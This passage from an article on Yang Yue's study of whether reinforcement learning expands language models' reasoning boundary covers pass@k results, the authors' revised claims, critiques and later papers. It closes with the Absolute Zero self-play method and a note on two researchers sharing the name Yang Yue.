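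The same scores complicate the claim that RL narrows the boundary. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1, compared with 69.2 for both PPO and RLOO and 69.7 for Reinforce++. On MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model's 96.2. At this stage of training, RL had greatly improved first-attempt accuracy with little or no loss of coverage.

The cost appeared when the researchers trained for longer with GRPO:

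| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

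From step 150 to step 450 of training, first-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems. Over the same period, the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 4.4 points.

Several changes to the training or sampling helped only a little or made things worse:

- With 32 answers per problem instead of 8, the trained model did slightly better at large k, but the base model still overtook it. This run was stopped at 220 steps for lack of computing resources.
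- A penalty for moving away from the base model (a KL penalty) left pass@1 about the same and greatly reduced pass@128.
- RL makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers raised its sampling temperature until they were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced variety therefore explains part of the loss, but not all of it.

### A check on a larger model

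Most of these models were small by the standards of 2025, and RL might work differently at a larger scale. In April, Yue's group was working on comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, but had to give up. No company offered public access to R1-Zero, and on the group's own machines it produced only about 50 tokens per second, so a response of the maximum length they allowed would take about 11 minutes. The group also couldn't isolate the effect of RL in o1, because OpenAI had not released its base model, or in Qwen3-235B, because its developers had mixed RL with other training.

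Yue and colleagues chose Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained from Mistral Medium 3 using only RL. They described its performance as comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. On the first attempt, Magistral Medium solved about seven more problems than Mistral Medium 3 on AIME24 and eight more on AIME25. The lead shrank steadily with more attempts, until there was little or no difference.

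This supports the view that RL had mainly improved sampling efficiency, but the result is weaker than the clear reversal in the smaller models. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three points. The evidence from other large models was also limited. In their reply to reviewers, Yue and colleagues added results for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, but tested it on only 100 MATH500 problems.

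### Why Go may be different

Yue and colleagues suggested two reasons RL discovers strategies in Go but apparently not in language models. The first is the number of possibilities, which they estimated in a talk at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's responses. The second is the starting point. A Go program can begin with random moves and still win some games, but a language model that began with random words would almost never receive a reward, so it has to start from what it learned in pretraining.

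That earlier training makes success possible but also limits the search. The model mostly tries approaches that were already likely. When it departs from them, the result is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training pushes it back towards the likely approaches.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. AlphaGo is also an awkward example, because the version that played move 37 had first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. At least in Go, learning from people evidently doesn't prevent a program from finding new strategies later.

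### How the claim changed

The first version, in April 2025, made the broadest claims. Yue and colleagues wrote that RLVR "does not, in fact, elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns" and reported that base models caught up with the RL models on every benchmark and in every model family "without exception". On the project page, they said that all correct solutions from the RL models already existed in the base models' distribution.

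In a July abstract for an ICML workshop, Yue and colleagues limited the finding to "the current state of RLVR" and said the boundary "often narrows" with training. They still wrote that current training did not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns. In the October revision, they added the Magistral experiment and left open whether the pattern would hold if developers spent as much computation on RL as on pretraining. They also acknowledged the few problems that only the RL model had solved, although they still wrote in the summary that all of the RL model's reasoning paths were present in the base model.

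By the NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues had largely replaced the claim that RL narrows the reasoning boundary with a more cautious one, closer to the data, that the gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary". They also said that RLVR in the open-source community "may not yet" have delivered an AlphaGo moment. In the October text they had written that pass@256 falls with longer training, but in the talk they said only that it "does not increase".

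Yue and colleagues had already qualified their findings on the April project page, where they answered readers who took the paper to mean that RL was useless or could never take a model beyond its base. They rejected both readings, saying that RL was useful because models needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, and that larger models or more training data might change the result. They also had not meant pass@k as a measure of practical value, since a user with 256 answers still has to find the correct one. In the talk, they suggested that RL might find new strategies with more varied training problems, better exploration methods, rewards for intermediate steps, and access to tools and outside information.

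## Awards, objections and the work that followed

Yue and colleagues won a best paper award at the AI for Math workshop of ICML 2025, where Yang Yue presented the study on 18 July. NeurIPS 2025 later chose four best papers and three runners-up, and the study was one of the runners-up. The selection committee praised a "masterfully executed and critically important negative finding" about a widely accepted belief. It also accepted the finding that RL narrows the range of solutions a model explores, and hoped the result would lead to new forms of RL that could expand what language models can work out.

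### Do many attempts reward lucky guesses?

Pass@k overstates the ability of base models if they get more of their correct answers by luck than RL models do. Against this, Yue and colleagues pointed to their programming results and the reasoning they had checked by hand. They also saw a similar trend on MATH500, where many answers contain roots, fractions or symbols that are hard to guess.

In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K after "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the k attempts has both the right answer and correct reasoning. The two measures can differ widely on hard problems. Suppose a base model gets the right answer in 2% of its attempts, but only a tenth of those attempts have correct reasoning. Over 256 attempts, its pass@k is 99% and its CoT-Pass@K is 40%.

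Wen and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning and found that RL models kept their lead on AIME problems even at large k. They concluded that RLVR encourages correct reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Their objection is strongest on AIME, where guessing is easiest and Yue's hand-checked sample was tiny. It is much weaker on GSM8K, where nearly all of the base model's inspected successes included a valid argument, and it does not explain the programming results.

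### Does longer training move the boundary?

The longest training run that Yue's group did itself had 450 steps. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts they allowed.

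Such claims are hard to settle because an ability that seems new can also appear in the starting model when it gets more attempts, as the dispute over AceReason-Nemotron had shown.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in Yue's study, became able or unable to solve within 256 attempts as RL went on. A "non-trivial fraction" of the problems that the base model had failed became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. The model also lost the ability to solve some problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so a flat or falling pass@256 can hide some real learning.

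Chance explains some of this movement. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and it may then solve the problem on a retest without having learned anything. But the researchers also tested this more directly by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which chance does not easily explain.

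The losses seem to come mainly from problems the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains them with a simplified model in which a problem has one right and one wrong approach. Because each round of training includes only a few answers, training can lock in the wrong approach before the right one appears.

According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model forgets easy problems as it learns hard ones. In subjects where it has trained heavily, this forgetting hides the gain. In less familiar subjects it forgets little, so pass@k can rise. This could help explain why Liu and colleagues saw an expansion on varied tasks while Yue's group saw none in mathematics.

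A model can also get help with problems it never solves. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used only 128 such problems. Its teacher-guided method is called backward chaining, in which a learner usually starts near the end of a solution and gradually does more of it alone. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the results matched or exceeded those of ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems, and pass@k on AIME improved at every k up to 256. The boundary can evidently move, but because a teacher helps, as in distillation, this is weaker evidence about RL alone.

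### A test of 20 released models

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they had started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before they answered. Each model wrote eight answers to every problem under a fixed limit on length, and Shan Yang split the change in first-attempt accuracy into three parts:

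change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from answering before the tokens run out, and reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model does finish. Reach is the RL model's score on problems that the starting model finished all eight times but always got wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model failed in the same way. The subtraction corrects for bad luck, since either model can fail all eight times on a problem it sometimes solves.

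Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Most of that did not come from new knowledge. On problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models scored 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

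Shan Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. For 121 of them, the checks gave this result:

| Explanation | Problems |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The RL model's advantage disappeared in a fresh run | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The RL model's advantage held up | 3 |

Two of the other 23 also held up, which makes five out of 144, or 3.5%.

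These results extend Yue's finding to models that had already learned to reason at length, mostly through distillation. They also depend on how reach is defined. Reach leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved raises reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, the successor to Liu's model. Across the models, however, the number of training steps had little relation to a stricter measure of reach, with a correlation of 0.13, so longer training alone does not seem to be enough to increase reach.

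A smaller study suggests the same, though on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training had mainly taught the model to format its answers consistently, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

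### Can RL combine old skills into new ones?

Reliability and reach may be less separate than Shan Yang's formula makes them look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(solution) = pⁿ

If a model has a probability p = 0.5 of getting each step right, its chance of completing a 20-step solution is about one in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises p to 0.9, the chance becomes 12%, and the model will usually succeed within a few dozen attempts. It can then solve a problem beyond its earlier reasoning boundary without having learned any new steps. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows why two models that use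 overlapping steps may still differ in which problems they can solve.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using invented functions that transform strings of text. Their model first learned the individual functions. RL on short combinations then taught it to work out longer ones, and the skill carried over to a different kind of task. Because the functions were invented, the researchers knew which skills the model had already practised, which they can't know about a model trained on much of the internet.

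Zhang, Neubig and colleagues reached a more conditional answer in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They found that RL extends a model's abilities when the training problems are slightly harder than those it has already mastered. For example, if pretraining covered calculations with 2 to 10 operations, RL should use problems with a few more. A survey of the debate, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that RL sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

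Skills that a model learns this way can still fail on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the code of a string function and an output, and asked it for two different inputs that produce that output. For instance, a function that replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5 turns both 27 and 72 into 22. The model could work backwards through the code, which Pang and Wang called derivation, or try one string after another.

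After RL on 50,000 tasks, the model solved about 90% of similar tasks that used functions it had not seen, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. On three of the four harder test sets, derivation fell below 50% of responses. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the tasks only asked for more answers, but dropped to 6% when the functions changed the length of the string. In many failures, the model looped through guesses until it hit its token limit.

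Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training tasks with functions that have exactly one input for each output. Although these tasks were less like the tests because they had a single answer, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. The model could already use the better method, but whether it did so under unfamiliar conditions depended on the training tasks. Kang and Yue's video experiments had likewise shown that good results within the training range are a poor guide to results outside it.

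### Yue's explanation and proposed remedies

In his NeurIPS talk, Yue named two obstacles besides the vast number of possible responses. A language model explores by sampling one token at a time, which produces many small variations in wording but rarely a different plan. It also gets a reward only for a complete correct answer, so an attempt with nine good steps and one bad one earns no more than a nonsensical attempt.

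Later experiments support the last point most directly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action once training has included enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate this number in advance, and it held across learning rates, versions of GRPO and model sizes. In Shan Yang's own training run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate on a physics problem likewise rose only after the model had solved it at least once.

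As a workaround, Yue and colleagues suggested adding more variety during pretraining or supervised training, before RL starts. Their longer-term proposals address the obstacles themselves:

- **Larger models and more varied problems.** A wide range of difficulty would give the model a natural curriculum, in which success on easier problems prepares it for harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case, because the problems that most require new reasoning otherwise provide no reward to learn from.
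- **Better exploration.** The model could build on its earlier attempts, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly revises programs and keeps the most successful versions. Independent sampling starts from nothing each time.
- **Feedback on unfinished solutions.** A second network could estimate how promising a partial solution is. Yue had made a comparable change in offline RL, when ODPR rated individual steps and ReD had rated only whole attempts.
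- **Tools and outside information.** These would give the model material that its pretraining did not contain.

The curriculum proposal has the most support so far, from the work on slightly harder problems and the training on problems with no early successes. However, Shan Yang's experiment gives reason not to expect too much from extra information. Explaining the physical situation, in five different ways, did not measurably improve results on new problems beyond ordinary RL.

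AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, which makes it harder to believe that trained language models can only reproduce familiar solutions. It is unclear how much RL contributed to the proofs, because there is no matching test of the base models and the systems also relied on other training, large amounts of computation and, in some cases, human guidance.

### Absolute Zero

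*Absolute Zero*, a May 2025 paper that Yue co-wrote and Andrew Zhao led, dealt with where training problems come from. A single language model invents short programming tasks and tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. This stage needs no problems written by people, although the model has learned from human text and code in pretraining.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1:

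- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees examples such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11, and has to write the program.

The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a task, its reward depends on s, the share of attempts that solve it:

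reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

A task the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This encourages tasks that are difficult but possible, and they can become harder as the model improves.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5 programming models. Average scores across programming and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. The 7-billion model did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

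These scores measure accuracy on one attempt, so they do not test the limit that Yue had described a month earlier. A test would need to compare the trained and base models over hundreds of attempts. The reward also imposes part of that limit, since a task that the model never solves earns no reward. But the method provides the kind of moving curriculum that Yue later recommended, and improvement on one set of tasks could make the next set solvable.

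### Work since 2025

As of June 2026, Yue's Hugging Face profile listed no papers from that year. It may be missing some, since it also omits some of his early papers.

Another LeapLab researcher called Yang Yue, apparently the second of that name, has a separate Hugging Face profile. It lists several papers from 2026, including *Lens*, on training text-to-image models. It also lists AdaFocus V2 and EfficientTrain, which makes it much more likely that the image- and video-recognition papers with Yulin Wang are his and not 乐洋's. It is unclear which Yang Yue from LeapLab is third author of *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the group's prize-winning ICML paper on diffusion language models, because neither profile lists it and the paper does not give the name in Chinese characters.
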